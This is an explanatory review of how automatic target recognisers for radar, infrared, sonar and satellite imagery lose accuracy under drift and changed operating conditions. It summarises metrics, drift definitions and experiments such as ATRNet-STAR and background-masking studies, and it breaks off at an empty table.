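# Performance Degradation and Drift Detection in Safety-Critical Target Recognition

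## How target recognisers are scored and what drift means

Automatic target recognition (ATR) uses algorithms to find and name objects of interest in sensor data. The objects are mostly vehicles, ships, aircraft or mines, and the sensors include cameras, thermal imagers, laser scanners, sonar and radar. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, write that militaries want ATR to improve intelligence, reduce attacks on civilians and friendly forces, and let platforms operate autonomously. Civilian agencies use the same methods to monitor shipping and fisheries.

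A target recogniser today is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network's many numerical weights until it gives the right answers on a set of example images. The weights then stay fixed while the recogniser is in service, even as the sensor ages, snow falls, or the opposing army changes its vehicles or hides them better. *Drift* is change over time in the data that reach a working model. *Degradation* is a fall in the model's performance, whatever the cause. Either can happen without the other, so a monitor (a separate procedure that checks the recogniser or its inputs for signs of change) may detect harmless drift and miss degradation.

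### From radar echo to class label

Much of the public research on ATR uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms an image of the ground by combining the echoes that a moving sensor collects along its path. The radar supplies its own illumination, so it works at night. It also works in nearly all weather.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, describe the whole processing chain for their collection of vehicle images. A drone carries the radar past a parked vehicle at 10 metres a second. The radar's antennas send out pulses and record the echoes, while satellite positioning and motion sensors track the drone because software must later correct for its wobble. A focusing algorithm turns the record into a grid of complex numbers, each of which holds the strength and phase of the echo from one small patch. One axis of this grid is distance along the radar's line of sight, which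 distorts the vehicle's shape, so a further step projects the grid onto the ground. A final step compresses the values into the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image. Replacing the motion sensors or altering the final compression changes the recogniser's input, even when the recogniser and the vehicle stay the same.

The radar image looks little like a photograph. Bright points mark corners and flat plates that reflect the pulse back to the radar, while much of the rest of the vehicle stays dark. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists effects that make such images hard to read. Speckle is graininess caused by interference between echoes from many small reflectors within one patch. Layover makes a tall object appear to lean towards the radar, because its top is nearer the radar than its base. The object also casts a radar shadow behind it, from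 which no echo returns.

The length of that shadow depends on the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the sensor looks at the target. On flat ground, it equals the object's height divided by the tangent of the angle. A vehicle three metres high casts a shadow of about 11 metres at 15°, 5 metres at 30° and 3 metres at 45°. Zhou and colleagues note that even a small change in depression angle, or in the compass direction of the view, may also alter which bright points dominate.

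Vehicles take up a tiny part of a radar image that covers many square kilometres, so recognisers often work in stages. Zhou and colleagues trace the classical design to Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, in 1993. Pre-screening discards ground that clearly holds no target, discrimination removes natural clutter from what is left, and classification assigns a class to each remaining object. The classifier takes a small cut-out around the object, commonly 128 by 128 pixels, and produces one number for each possible class, with the numbers adding up to one. The class with the largest number becomes the label, and that number is the confidence score. The operator receives a report only if the score passes a threshold.

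Early papers often used "detection" to mean pre-screening alone, whereas Zhou and colleagues use it to mean pre-screening and discrimination together. A detection figure from the 1990s may therefore cover less of the task than a recent one.

Nothing in this chain feeds back into the weights. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) write in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that most machine-learning systems analyse a set of historical data and produce a model of the world as it was at that time. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, distinguish methods that retrain after detecting a change from methods that update the model continuously. But updating a classifier in this way requires a steady supply of labels, which are verified identities of objects, and nobody can inspect a vehicle behind enemy lines up close to confirm what it is. Approval is another obstacle, because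 testers examine one particular set of weights, and a model that kept changing would soon no longer be the one they had passed.

### Four measures and one example

A tester who knows the true label of every object can count four things: targets reported, targets missed, non-targets reported as targets, and non-targets correctly ignored. The *probability of detection* is the share of real targets that the recogniser reports. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets. *Precision* is the share of reported targets that are real. The *base rate* is the share of real targets among all objects examined, which depends on the place, not the recogniser.

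Probability of detection and false-alarm rate start from what an object is. Precision starts from what the recogniser reported, and since an operator in the field has only the reports to go on, it is the figure she needs in order to know how far to trust one. With D for the probability of detection, F for the false-alarm rate and B for the base rate,

precision = D × B / (D × B + F × (1 − B)).

Suppose that a recogniser examines 100,000 objects. The table works out four cases.

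| Base rate | Probability of detection | False-alarm rate | Real targets reported | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.01 | 4,750 | 950 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.01 | 475 | 995 | 32% |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.03 | 4,250 | 2,850 | 60% |
| 0.5% | 0.85 | 0.03 | 425 | 2,985 | 12% |

The recogniser is the same in the top two rows. The second row has a tenth as many targets and slightly more non-targets, so false alarms outnumber correct reports. An operator who learned to trust the system at the higher base rate would now be wrong about two reports in three.

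A report multiplies the odds that an object is a target by D/F, which is 95 for the unchanged recogniser. At a base rate of 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19 and end at 5 to 1; at 0.5%, they start at 1 to 199 and end at roughly 1 to 2. For the degraded recogniser in the lower two rows, the multiplier is only 28, mostly because the false-alarm rate is higher. At the 5% base rate, precision would still be 82% if only the probability of detection had fallen, but 62.5% if only the false-alarm rate had risen. Precision does not measure missed targets, which may well be the more serious loss.

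Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides nearly all of this. It rises from 98.8% in the top row to 99.0% in the second, even though precision falls sharply. In the bottom row, accuracy is still 96.9% although seven in eight reports are wrong, and a device that never reported anything would score 99.5%.

Much of the SAR literature reports accuracy on collections in which every cropped image contains a vehicle. These tests measure how well a classifier tells one vehicle from another, but because they include no non-targets, they can't measure its false-alarm rate or estimate its precision in the field.

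*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a recogniser is well calibrated, nine in ten of the objects to which it assigns a confidence of 0.9 belong to the class it named. A change of base rate upsets this too. If a recogniser is well calibrated at a base rate of 5% and gives an image a 0.83 probability of being a target, the correct probability for the same image at a base rate of 0.5% is 0.32. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes a correction that applies Bayes' theorem by multiplying the probability of each class by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The correction is exact if each class looks the way it did before and somebody knows the new base rate, which is hard to know in a war zone.

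### Kinds of drift

Write X for the image of an object and Y for its true class. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of image and class, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y).

P(X) is how often each image turns up. P(Y|X) is the probability of each class given the image, which amounts to the right answer unless the image is ambiguous. P(Y) is how often each class turns up, and P(X|Y) is how often each image turns up within a class. Drift is any change in P(X,Y) over time, and the main kinds differ in which of these factors changes. The definitions below follow *Distribution Shift*, a page in the documentation for DataEval, a software library for analysing and monitoring data.

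In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. DataEval's example is a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime images and then used in heavy fog. A truck in fog is still a truck, but the training data held few foggy images, so there is little reason to expect the recogniser to classify them correctly.

In *prior shift*, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. As in the base-rate example, a recogniser might move from a border where one object in twenty is an armoured vehicle to one where it is one in two hundred, with the same vehicles, terrain and sensor. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* that this can also change P(Y|X). When two classes look alike, a classifier learns to predict the more common one, and a shift in P(Y) can reverse which one that is.

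*Concept drift* is a change in the correct label for a given input. Another of DataEval's examples is a new vehicle variant that resembles an existing class but belongs to a different one. The authority that defines the classes can also cause concept drift, for instance by deciding that a truck with a gun on its bed now counts as a combat vehicle. In pure concept drift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), stays the same.

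An *unseen class* is a type of object missing from the training data. Webb and colleagues express this as a probability P(Y=y) that is zero at one time and positive later. A simple classifier trained on ten vehicle types will label an eleventh type as one of those ten, sometimes with high confidence. The Bayes correction can't help here because it divides by the old frequency, which is zero.

One physical cause can produce different kinds of drift. DataEval's *Drift* lists sensor degradation among the causes of covariate shift, which is correct as long as the worn sensor's images of one class do not match those that another class used to produce. In an example from Souza and colleagues, two classes differ in a single measured value, and then every reading rises by two units. Readings that used to mark one class now come from the other, so the right answer for a given reading has changed even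 though the objects are the same. A radar whose gain gradually rises could cause this problem for any recogniser that relies on brightness. Souza and colleagues also see no reason to believe the earlier claim that P(X) and P(Y|X) rarely change at the same time.

### Where authors disagree about the names

Authors use these terms inconsistently. Webb and colleagues call every change in P(X,Y) concept drift, which would include both fog and rare targets. They also give "prior probability shift" as a common name for a change in P(Y|X), though most authors use it for a change in P(Y). Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), who collected two decades of terms for *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, found "covariate shift" used for any change in P(X) and "virtual drift" for a change in P(X) that leaves the correct answers unchanged. Khan and Sadaoui treat the two terms as synonyms. Prior shift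 is also called label shift, target shift and global drift. A reader therefore cannot tell from "concept drift" in the title of a monitoring paper which factor changed in its experiments.

Researchers also disagree substantively about whether the definition of covariate shift should depend on the direction of cause. Souza and colleagues restate a scheme that Moreno-Torres and others published in 2012, which sorts problems by whether the features produce the class or the class produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. The scheme allows covariate shift only where the features produce the class. Target recognition is more like diagnosis, since the vehicle produces the echo, so on a strict reading fog changes P(X|Y) and counts as concept shift. Webb and colleagues doubt that the causal condition is worth having, because real problems mix the directions and many learning methods use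 only the correlation. Their view seems more useful for a recogniser in fog, because its user needs to know whether the right answer for a given image has changed.

The definitions also overlap. If two classes, say ships and oil tanks, never produce identical images, then a fall in the proportion of ships meets both definitions. It is prior shift because each class still looks as it did, and it is covariate shift because the mix of images has changed while the right answer for each image has not. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes the ambiguity by reserving "covariate shift" for cases in which P(X|Y) changes too. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) goes further and holds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two. This matters in practice because prior shift calls for rescaled probabilities, whereas covariate shift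 may call for new training images.

### Pace, recurrence and opponents

The pace of a change affects how soon anyone can notice it. A *sudden* change moves the data from one stable state to another almost at once, as when a software update alters how a radar forms its images. *Gradual* change is slower and comes in more than one form. An ageing sensor passes through many intermediate states. A drone fleet that gets its new radar one aircraft at a time produces a mixture of two distinct kinds of image, in which the new kind slowly replaces the old. Many authors call the first form *incremental* and reserve *gradual* for the second, though not all make the distinction.

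*Recurring* change returns to an earlier state, as the seasons do. Webb and colleagues measure the magnitude of a drift as the distance between its first and last states, and its path length as the sum of the steps between them. Over a full year, the magnitude of seasonal drift is close to zero but the path is long. An analyst who compared this June's images with last June's would find no drift, even if the recogniser had failed from November to March.

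An *opponent* can also cause change, at any pace. Khan and Sadaoui describe payment fraudsters who moved step by step from stolen credit cards to virtual cards and bots. In target recognition, opponents use camouflage, decoys and jamming. Unlike the weather, an opponent looks for a recogniser's weak spots and keeps using whatever works. Such change can also be limited to a few cases, as in an example from Webb and colleagues where a new form of fraud changes the correct answers for those cases and no others. Similarly, a new kind of netting over one type of missile launcher would affect only that type, and the average score over all objects would hardly change.

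### Drift without degradation, and degradation without visible drift

Suppose a recogniser is right about 95% of images, whether they were taken over grass or sand. The unit using it moves, and the mix of images goes from four-fifths grass to four-fifths sand. The input distribution has changed a great deal, but accuracy is still 95%. If accuracy over sand were only 70%, the same move would reduce overall accuracy from 90% to 75%. A monitor that uses only the images cannot distinguish between these cases. Bayram and colleagues warn that methods of this type can raise false alerts, which are warnings given when nothing relevant has changed. DataEval describes a small example in which a change of lighting alters the pixel values but not the model's confidence in its predictions.

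In the reverse case, the objects change but every image stays the same. The recogniser in the top row of the table faces 5,000 real tanks among 100,000 objects. If the opponent replaces half of those tanks with decoys that return exactly the same echo, the recogniser still sends out 5,700 reports with the same confidence scores. But 2,375 of them now point at decoys, so precision falls from 83% to 42%. This is pure concept drift, and only a check on the objects themselves can reveal it. A perfect decoy is an idealisation; real ones differ from a tank in some way, and a sharper sensor may show the difference.

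A recogniser can perform worse in the field than expected even if nothing has changed over time. Bayram and colleagues point out that the training data may have been too limited to cover the problem, in which case the recogniser was never as good as its test score suggested.

### Standard and extended operating conditions

Radar researchers describe altered circumstances in terms of *operating conditions*, the target, sensor and environment settings under which a recogniser is trained, tested or used. The distinction between standard and extended operating conditions is tied to MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection of military vehicle images that an American defence programme made in the 1990s. Liu and colleagues report that more than half of all SAR ATR studies still rely on it.

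Under *standard operating conditions*, the training images typically show ten vehicle types at a depression angle of 17°, and the test images show the same types at 15°. Under *extended operating conditions*, the test images differ more from the training images. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list depression angles up to 45°, vehicles with movable parts in other positions, alternative equipment, different versions of the same type, and partial concealment. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) includes a typical case, with training images at 17° and test images of four vehicle types at 30°. Recognisers that do very well under standard conditions often do worse under extended ones.

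The terms "standard operating conditions" and "extended operating conditions" have no fixed definitions. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 different set-ups called standard and more than 33 called extended, so two papers that report scores for "extended operating conditions" may have run quite different tests. The number of vehicle types also varies. MSTAR has images from 30° and 45° for only a few types, and the most common test of depression angle uses just three, in both training and testing. Random guessing would be right a third of the time in that test and a tenth of the time in the standard test, so comparing the two scores may understate the effect of the angle.

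Standard conditions are narrow, because most of the public images come from one location. Recognition rates can stay high even when the target is absent from the image, because the background alone is enough to identify the class. A recogniser that has learned the background instead of the target would therefore pass. Some extended tests are also artificial. Researchers often imitate concealment by setting part of an image to zero, but Liu and colleagues, who used radar to image vehicles among real trees and buildings, found that real concealment looks different.

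The set-ups that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found most often in the literature vary the depression angle, vehicle version, noise, concealment and resolution. These variations change how known vehicles look, but they don't add vehicle types that were missing from training or change the base rate of targets, since every image is supposed to contain one.

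## Controlled experiments on changed viewing conditions

In a controlled experiment on degradation, researchers train a recogniser under one set of operating conditions, change one of those conditions, and test the recogniser on objects whose identity they know. Because they control the change, they can attribute a fall in accuracy to it and measure the fall. But testing at a depression angle of 45° does not show them how often an aircraft in service will have to view objects at that angle. They also cannot tell how fast a recogniser declines, because they change the condition in a single step.

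### From MSTAR to ATRNet-STAR

The MSTAR collection of the 1990s made tests under changed viewing conditions routine. Its radar had a resolution of about 30 centimetres and viewed each vehicle from all sides, in steps of about one degree. Deep networks now score nearly 99% on it under standard conditions, which leaves little room to distinguish between methods. The test with a changed depression angle is harder. In their 2020 survey, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf averaged the published results for this test and found that methods trained at 17° scored 98.15% at 30° and 76.32% at 45°. Scores at 45° also varied widely. Among the eighteen methods the survey lists individually, the best scored 91.7% and the worst 36.3%, which is hardly better than guessing among three vehicles.

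These averages come from an earlier generation of methods. Only one of them was a convolutional network, the type that already led under standard conditions, and most of the others rebuilt each test image from a few stored training images. The task was also fairly easy, since the methods only had to distinguish a self-propelled howitzer, a scout car and an anti-aircraft gun. Every team could see the test images while tuning its method, which probably raised the scores.

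Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR, released in 2025, as a harder replacement. They parked 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to trucks, in a city, at a factory and on sandstone, and 11 of those types also in woodland and on bare soil. The radar imaged them at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. It used two frequency bands, X and the higher Ku, and four polarizations, each pairing the direction in which the transmitted waves vibrate with the direction the receiver picks up. Most flights were on dry nights with little wind, so the collection can't be used to measure how rain or snow affects a recogniser.

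For the standard test, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of the images to the training set and the rest to the test set. For each of the other tests, they split the images by a single condition. They ran all the tests on ten networks. The table gives the range of scores across the ten and the individual scores of two, ConvNeXt and SARATR-X. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network trained first on ordinary photographs and then on radar images. SARATR-X is a *foundation model* for radar, meaning it first learned general features from a large pool of unlabelled images, here about 180,000 SAR images.

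| Condition changed | Training images | Test images | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Range over ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | random 70% | remaining 30% | 96.0% | 96.4% | 76.4–96.4% |
| Frequency band | X | Ku | 88.4% | 89.2% | 60.9–89.2% |
| Polarization | one | the other three | 83.1% | 84.6% | 49.0–84.6% |
| Depression angle | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 43.1% | 39.9% | 21.8–43.1% |
| Compass direction | 0–60° | 60–360° | 21.1% | 26.4% | 14.9–29.0% |
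| Scene | sandstone, bare soil | city, factory, woodland | 16.5% | 19.5% | 12.9–33.6% |

A new band or polarization lowers these two networks' scores by 7 to 13 points, and a new viewing angle or scene lowers them by 53 to 80. ConvNeXt scores 83.1% on the polarization test and 43.1% on the depression-angle test. Most of that 40-point difference must come from the angle itself, because both tests use the same number of training images (24,361). Having less training data could still explain part of the losses relative to the standard test, which allows 68,091 training images, while the others allow fewer than 28,000.

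In the depression-angle test, ConvNeXt scores 63.2% at 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°. MSTAR methods averaged 98% after a similar change to 30°, but they had to distinguish only three vehicles, whereas this test has forty, many of them alike and so easier to confuse. Accuracy varied less regularly with compass direction. All ten networks had trained on directions from 0° to 60° and did best between 300° and 360°, where SARATR-X reached 46.7%. Scores were lower between 60° and 120°, although that range is just as close to the training directions. Symmetry may explain this, since a view from 330° is roughly the mirror image of a view from 30°.

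A network's accuracy under standard conditions did not predict how well it did in the scene test. SARATR-X, the best network under standard conditions, identified 2.7% of targets correctly in woodland, about what random guessing among forty types would achieve. HDANet scored highest, at 33.6%, though it ranked only fifth under standard conditions. It had also been trained to separate the target from its surroundings. Two networks that used the phase of the echoes as well as their strength came next, with 29.7% and 26.1%, but they did worst when the band changed.

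Liu and colleagues also tested networks that had to locate and name the vehicle in the image. They scored these networks by *average precision*, the area under the curve that plots precision against the share of real targets found. Lowering a detector's threshold moves it along this curve, as it finds more targets but usually with lower precision. The best network averaged 95.5% over all vehicle types under standard conditions and 87.5% in a new band. No network exceeded 37.2% in new scenes or 33.5% at new depression angles.

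### Masking the vehicle or its surroundings

Liu and colleagues suspected that background interference caused much of the loss in new scenes. Shaya (2026) tested this directly in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* The paper is a single-author preprint, so other groups need to confirm its newer findings, although its code is public and its scores on whole images are close to the official baselines.

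Shaya traces the known background problem on MSTAR to work by Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004. Later, Belloni and others removed the background clutter from the test images of a trained classifier that had scored 98%. Its accuracy fell to 33%, almost as low as when they hid the vehicle instead (27%). This result is hard to interpret because altering images may lower the accuracy of a classifier trained only on whole ones, whatever the alteration hides.

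Shaya avoids this difficulty by training a new network for each kind of input and masking the training and test images in the same way. A square of fixed size covers the vehicle in every image. One network gets whole images, another gets images with the square blacked out, leaving only the background, and a third gets the contents of the square with everything outside it blacked out. Since the square is the same size for every vehicle, it can't reveal the vehicle's size. Its position might still offer a hint on ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles sit off-centre, so a further network gets only the square's position. All are ConvNeXt networks, and each score is an average over three training runs.

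Either the vehicle or the ground alone is enough for accuracy far above guessing. On MSTAR, the network scores 99.1% with whole images and 98.5% with only the vehicle. With the central 96 by 96 pixels black, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, it still scores 73.3%, where guessing would get 10%. In the standard test on ATRNet-STAR, accuracy is 90.8% with whole images, 87.3% with only the vehicle, and 63.3% with the vehicle removed, where guessing would get 2.5%. The position of the removed square alone gives 5.2%, so it explains little of the 63.3%.

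Shaya also points out that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. The standard ATRNet-STAR test splits its images at random, so the training set contains near-copies of many test images. The 96% in the table above is probably higher than the same network would score on new images taken under the same conditions, which makes the drops measured from it somewhat too large.

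The background-only score may also be slightly too high, because the black square may not hide all of a vehicle's radar shadow. At a depression angle of 15°, a car 1.5 metres high casts a shadow 5.6 metres long. If each pixel covers 12 to 15 centimetres, the radar's resolution, the square on ATRNet-STAR reaches only 5 or 6 metres from the vehicle's centre. Some of the 63.3% could then come from the tips of shadows, which contain information about the vehicle.

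Shaya next trained networks on the sandstone and bare-soil images and tested them in the city, factory and woodland scenes. The familiar-scene scores below come from images that Shaya held back from training.

| What the network gets | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Position of the square only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

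Background-only accuracy falls almost to the level achievable from the square's position alone, so what the network learned about the ground in one place is nearly useless in another. Shadow tips can't have contributed much either. A shadow's length depends on the vehicle's height in any location, so the tips would still have helped in the new one unless clutter hid them. The drop alone doesn't prove that the background does any harm, because a network could in principle ignore ground unlike any in its training data.

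Removing the background and leaving only the vehicle raises accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points, from 22.8% to 30.8%, with a rise in each of the three scenes. In the familiar scenes, it lowers accuracy by 2 points. If the background were merely useless in a new scene, removing it would leave accuracy unchanged. The vehicles, the scenes and the type of network are the same with and without the background, so background cues must be one cause of the fall in accuracy in new scenes. Unfamiliar ground may push the network towards a wrong class, or a network that could rely on the ground during training may have learned less about the vehicles. Shaya's results don't separate these two effects.

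However, most of the drop has another cause. Even with only the 80-by-80-pixel square around the vehicle, accuracy falls from 94.7% to 30.8%. Some of this may still be due to the background, because the median box around a vehicle is only 45 by 45 pixels, about a third of the square's area. The echoes from the vehicles also change. Liu and colleagues show that a building's shadow can hide a vehicle from the radar, and that layover can put a nearby tree's echo on top of the vehicle's.

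Shaya found that SARATR-X, which was first trained on radar images, depends more on the background than ConvNeXt, which was first trained on photographs. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scores 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, which is 6 and 4 points more than ConvNeXt, although the two networks score almost the same on whole images. In new scenes, SARATR-X scores 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% on the vehicle alone. Its developers trained it to fill in hidden parts of radar images, which may mostly have taught it the texture of terrain, but Shaya has not tested this explanation.

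One foundation model with one training recipe can't represent all foundation models. Even the ranking of these two networks in new scenes is unsettled, since Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X ahead of ConvNeXt and Shaya found it behind. Newer models are also trained differently. In *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from a model trained on photographs and continued its training on more than 360,000 radar images. They trained it to represent each spot in an image the same way after they changed the brightness and added artificial speckle. They report state-of-the-art results on most of their measures, which is one reason not to treat 33.6% as a ceiling for new scenes. But a model that handles speckle well could still use the ground as a clue to the vehicle's identity.

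### Gaps between viewing angles

A change of depression angle is easier to handle than a change of scene in one respect, because the operator always knows the angle. The operator still needs to know how close the nearest training angle has to be. Shaya trained networks on all 14 combinations of one, two or three of the four ATRNet-STAR angles and tested each network at the angles it lacked. Every network got 230 training images per vehicle type, regardless of how many angles they came from. All five scenes occur at every angle, so new scenes cannot explain any drop in accuracy, although the ground also looks different from a new angle.

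Average accuracy was between 71% and 89% at the training angles. It fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Training at more angles did not help. At a gap of 15°, networks with one training angle averaged 57.9% and networks with three averaged 56.3%. Images from a distant angle could lower accuracy if they replaced more useful ones. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, while one trained on the same number of images split between 15° and 30° scored 63.9%.

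Shaya summarises this as a loss of 15 to 20 points for every 15° of gap, but individual results vary widely around these averages. The network trained only at 45° scored 71.9% at 30° and 41.6% at 60°, although both are 15° away. It also scored higher at 15° (47.4%), which is 30° away, than at 60°. Shaya suggests that shadow length, layover and the main bright points all change fastest at steep angles. This is true of layover, but shadow length changes fastest at shallow angles. The shadow of a vehicle three metres high shortens by 6 metres between 15° and 30°, but by little more than one metre between 45° and 60°.

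Extra training images from one angle seem to help little when the test angle is very different. Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt was trained on about 600 images per vehicle type at 15°, compared with 230 for Shaya's. It did better at 30° (63.2% against 54.6%) and 45° (45.1% against 41.0%), but slightly worse at 60° (21.3% against 22.4%). The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in other details. Neither experiment could test a gap of 5° or 10°, because the collection has no images at those intermediate angles.

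### Updating part of a library

A user whose recogniser fails at a new angle would want to collect training images at that angle, but might obtain them for only most of the vehicle types. Shaya simulated this by giving 30 of the 40 types training images at both an old and a new angle, and the other ten types images at the old angle only. All types had the same total number of images. Shaya ran the experiment four times, so that each type went without new-angle images once, and compared the results with those of networks trained without new-angle images for any type.

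| Old angle → new angle | Accuracy when no type has new images | The ten types without new images | The thirty types with new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

The partial update harms recognition of the vehicle types it leaves out. When the angle changes from 15° to 60°, the update lowers their accuracy from 22.4% to 9.0%, and accuracy for one group of ten was 2.7%. Average accuracy over all forty types still rises from 22% to about 54%, so a tester who looked only at the average would miss that a quarter of the types had become harder to recognise.

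The network's errors suggest how this happens. At 60°, it labeled 89.5% of the images of left-out vehicles as one of the thirty types that had training images at that angle. These made up 98% of its errors on those vehicles, compared with the 77% expected if errors were spread evenly over the other types. Shaya attributes this to the training set, in which every 60° image showed one of those thirty types, so the look of that angle became a clue that the vehicle was one of them. The network had trained on all ten left-out types from another angle, so they were not unseen classes.

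Shaya describes such errors as confident identifications of a known vehicle, but the experiment counted labels and Shaya reports no confidence scores for them, so the network's confidence is unknown. The proposed remedy doesn't need confidence scores. Software would compare the new image's angle with the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle type, and pass the image to an analyst if the gap was large. This could work for angles because the sensor records them, but no instrument records how far a scene differs from those in the training set.

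### Blur in satellite photographs of ships

The radar experiments measured accuracy but did not show whether the recogniser's own output gives any sign of a problem. Agarwal, Vo and colleagues (2024) recorded both accuracy and the recogniser's output in *Effects of Model Drift on Ship Detection Models*. They trained YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on clear satellite photographs from a collection of 3,896, then tested it on images blurred by software to four different degrees. They call the blur a synthetic concept drift, but by the definitions used here it is covariate shift.

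| Width of the blur filter | Average precision | Mean confidence | Ships reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.777 | 0.606 | 603 |
| 5 pixels | 0.561 | 0.606 | 485 |
| 7 pixels | 0.417 | 0.579 | 388 |
| 9 pixels | 0.304 | 0.535 | 311 |
| 11 pixels | 0.197 | 0.480 | 222 |

The strongest blur reduced average precision by more than 74%, but mean confidence by only 20.8%. The mildest blur is more troubling because it reduced average precision by 28% without changing mean confidence.

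Part of the mismatch comes from how Agarwal and colleagues calculated mean confidence. The detector reports an object only if its confidence is at least 0.25, and the mean covers only reported objects. Suppose a detector scores four ships at 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, for a mean of 0.5. If blur then lowers every score by 0.1, the two weakest detections fall below the threshold and are dropped. The other two now score 0.7 and 0.5, so the mean rises to 0.6. A monitor that tracked mean confidence would miss the loss of half the ships.

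The number of reports followed average precision much more closely and fell by 63% at the strongest blur. It was a reliable sign of degradation in the experiment because every version of the test set contained the same ships. At sea, a drop in reports may only mean that there are fewer ships. Agarwal and colleagues call the work preliminary. Software blur is also a crude approximation of haze or a faulty lens. Haze, for example, lowers contrast as well as sharpness.

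Artificial changes are a wider problem in research on underwater cameras. According to *Why Domain Matters* (2026), two image collections built to study changed conditions define those conditions by synthetic style transfer, in which software gives one image the general look of another. Images taken in different physical conditions can then be grouped together. A score from such a test measures resistance to the software's effects, and it is uncertain how well the score predicts performance in murky water.

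### Infrared, mines and sonar

For infrared, the recent literature is clearer about what reduces accuracy than about how much is lost. A thermal image records heat, so a tank whose engine has been running looks different from the same tank after a cold night. *YOLOatr* (2025), which adapts a standard detector to military thermal imagery, lists weather, time of day, sensor calibration and viewpoint among the sources of variation. It attributes the lack of large labelled collections to military confidentiality and describes the latest algorithms as under-evaluated for this use. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes substantial differences within and between public infrared collections of civilian drone imagery, which vary in altitude, viewpoint, sensor, weather and time of day. When several of these change together, a fall in accuracy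 can't be attributed to any one of them.

Similarly, few studies have scored detectors of surface landmines under deliberately changed conditions. Drones and ground vehicles photograph the mines with ordinary cameras, and *SULAND v2* (2026) lists soil, vegetation, light, shadow, season and camera viewpoint among the conditions that may differ from those in the training images. The paper also warns that detectors may rely on features of a particular scene, the fault Shaya measured in radar. This would be especially dangerous in a mine detector, because mines are small and ground fills most of the image.

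Researchers have lacked the data to run such tests underwater. Synthetic aperture sonar works much like SAR but uses sound, and the vessel carrying it must hold a slow, very steady course. Zhang (2026) reports in *SCTD 3.0* that a day at sea often yields only a few dozen usable images. Earlier collections mostly covered one frequency, one viewing angle and one kind of seabed. Zhang's has more than 10,000 images, taken at frequencies including 240 and 450 kilohertz over mud, fine sand, gravel and rock, so researchers can now train on one frequency or seabed and test on another. Zhang describes a cliff-like drop in performance when recognisers that excel on familiar data are applied to a new region, frequency or view.

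A change of sonar does not always ruin a network's performance, though. *BenthicDINO* (2026) describes a network trained on sonar images of natural seabed that contained little or nothing man-made, then tested on images of shipwrecks in Lake Huron recorded by a different sonar. The paper reports that this network outlined the wrecks better than networks trained on labelled images from the Lake Huron collection itself. However, a shipwreck is much larger than a mine, and outlining one is a different task from naming a target. The test also compared two kinds of network at the same sites, so it did not measure how much accuracy the transferred network lost when the sonar and location changed.

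## Archive studies of unchanged models on later data

Dated archives can show how fast a model's performance declines in service, which controlled experiments can't. Researchers take labelled images or records that span months or years, train a model on everything up to some date, freeze its weights, and score it on later periods. Weather, sensors, people and objects may all change between two dates, and the researchers can't control any of these changes.

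A model may score lower on later data because it has aged or because the later data is harder for any model. Suppose a model scores 90% on held-back images from its own year and 80% on images from three years later. If a model trained on recent data scores only 82% on those later images, then eight of the ten lost points come from harder images and two from age. If the recent model scores 90%, age accounts for all ten. For a fair comparison, both models need about the same amount of training data, and the recent one must not have trained on the test images. *McUDI* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) makes this kind of comparison for software that predicts disk and computing-job failures, using one model that is never updated and another that is retrained after every period. Image researchers have seldom made the comparison cleanly.

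### Thermal video from one harbour

For *Seasons in Drift* (2021), Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues fixed a thermal camera above the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, and kept a two-minute clip from every half hour, 298 hours in all. They trained two standard person detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, on footage from February, the coldest month, and tested them on January, April and August. The three training sets came from the coldest day, the week starting that day, and the whole month. Each training and test set had just 100 labelled frames. The scores are average precision, counting a detection as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined area.

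| Detector | Training footage | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
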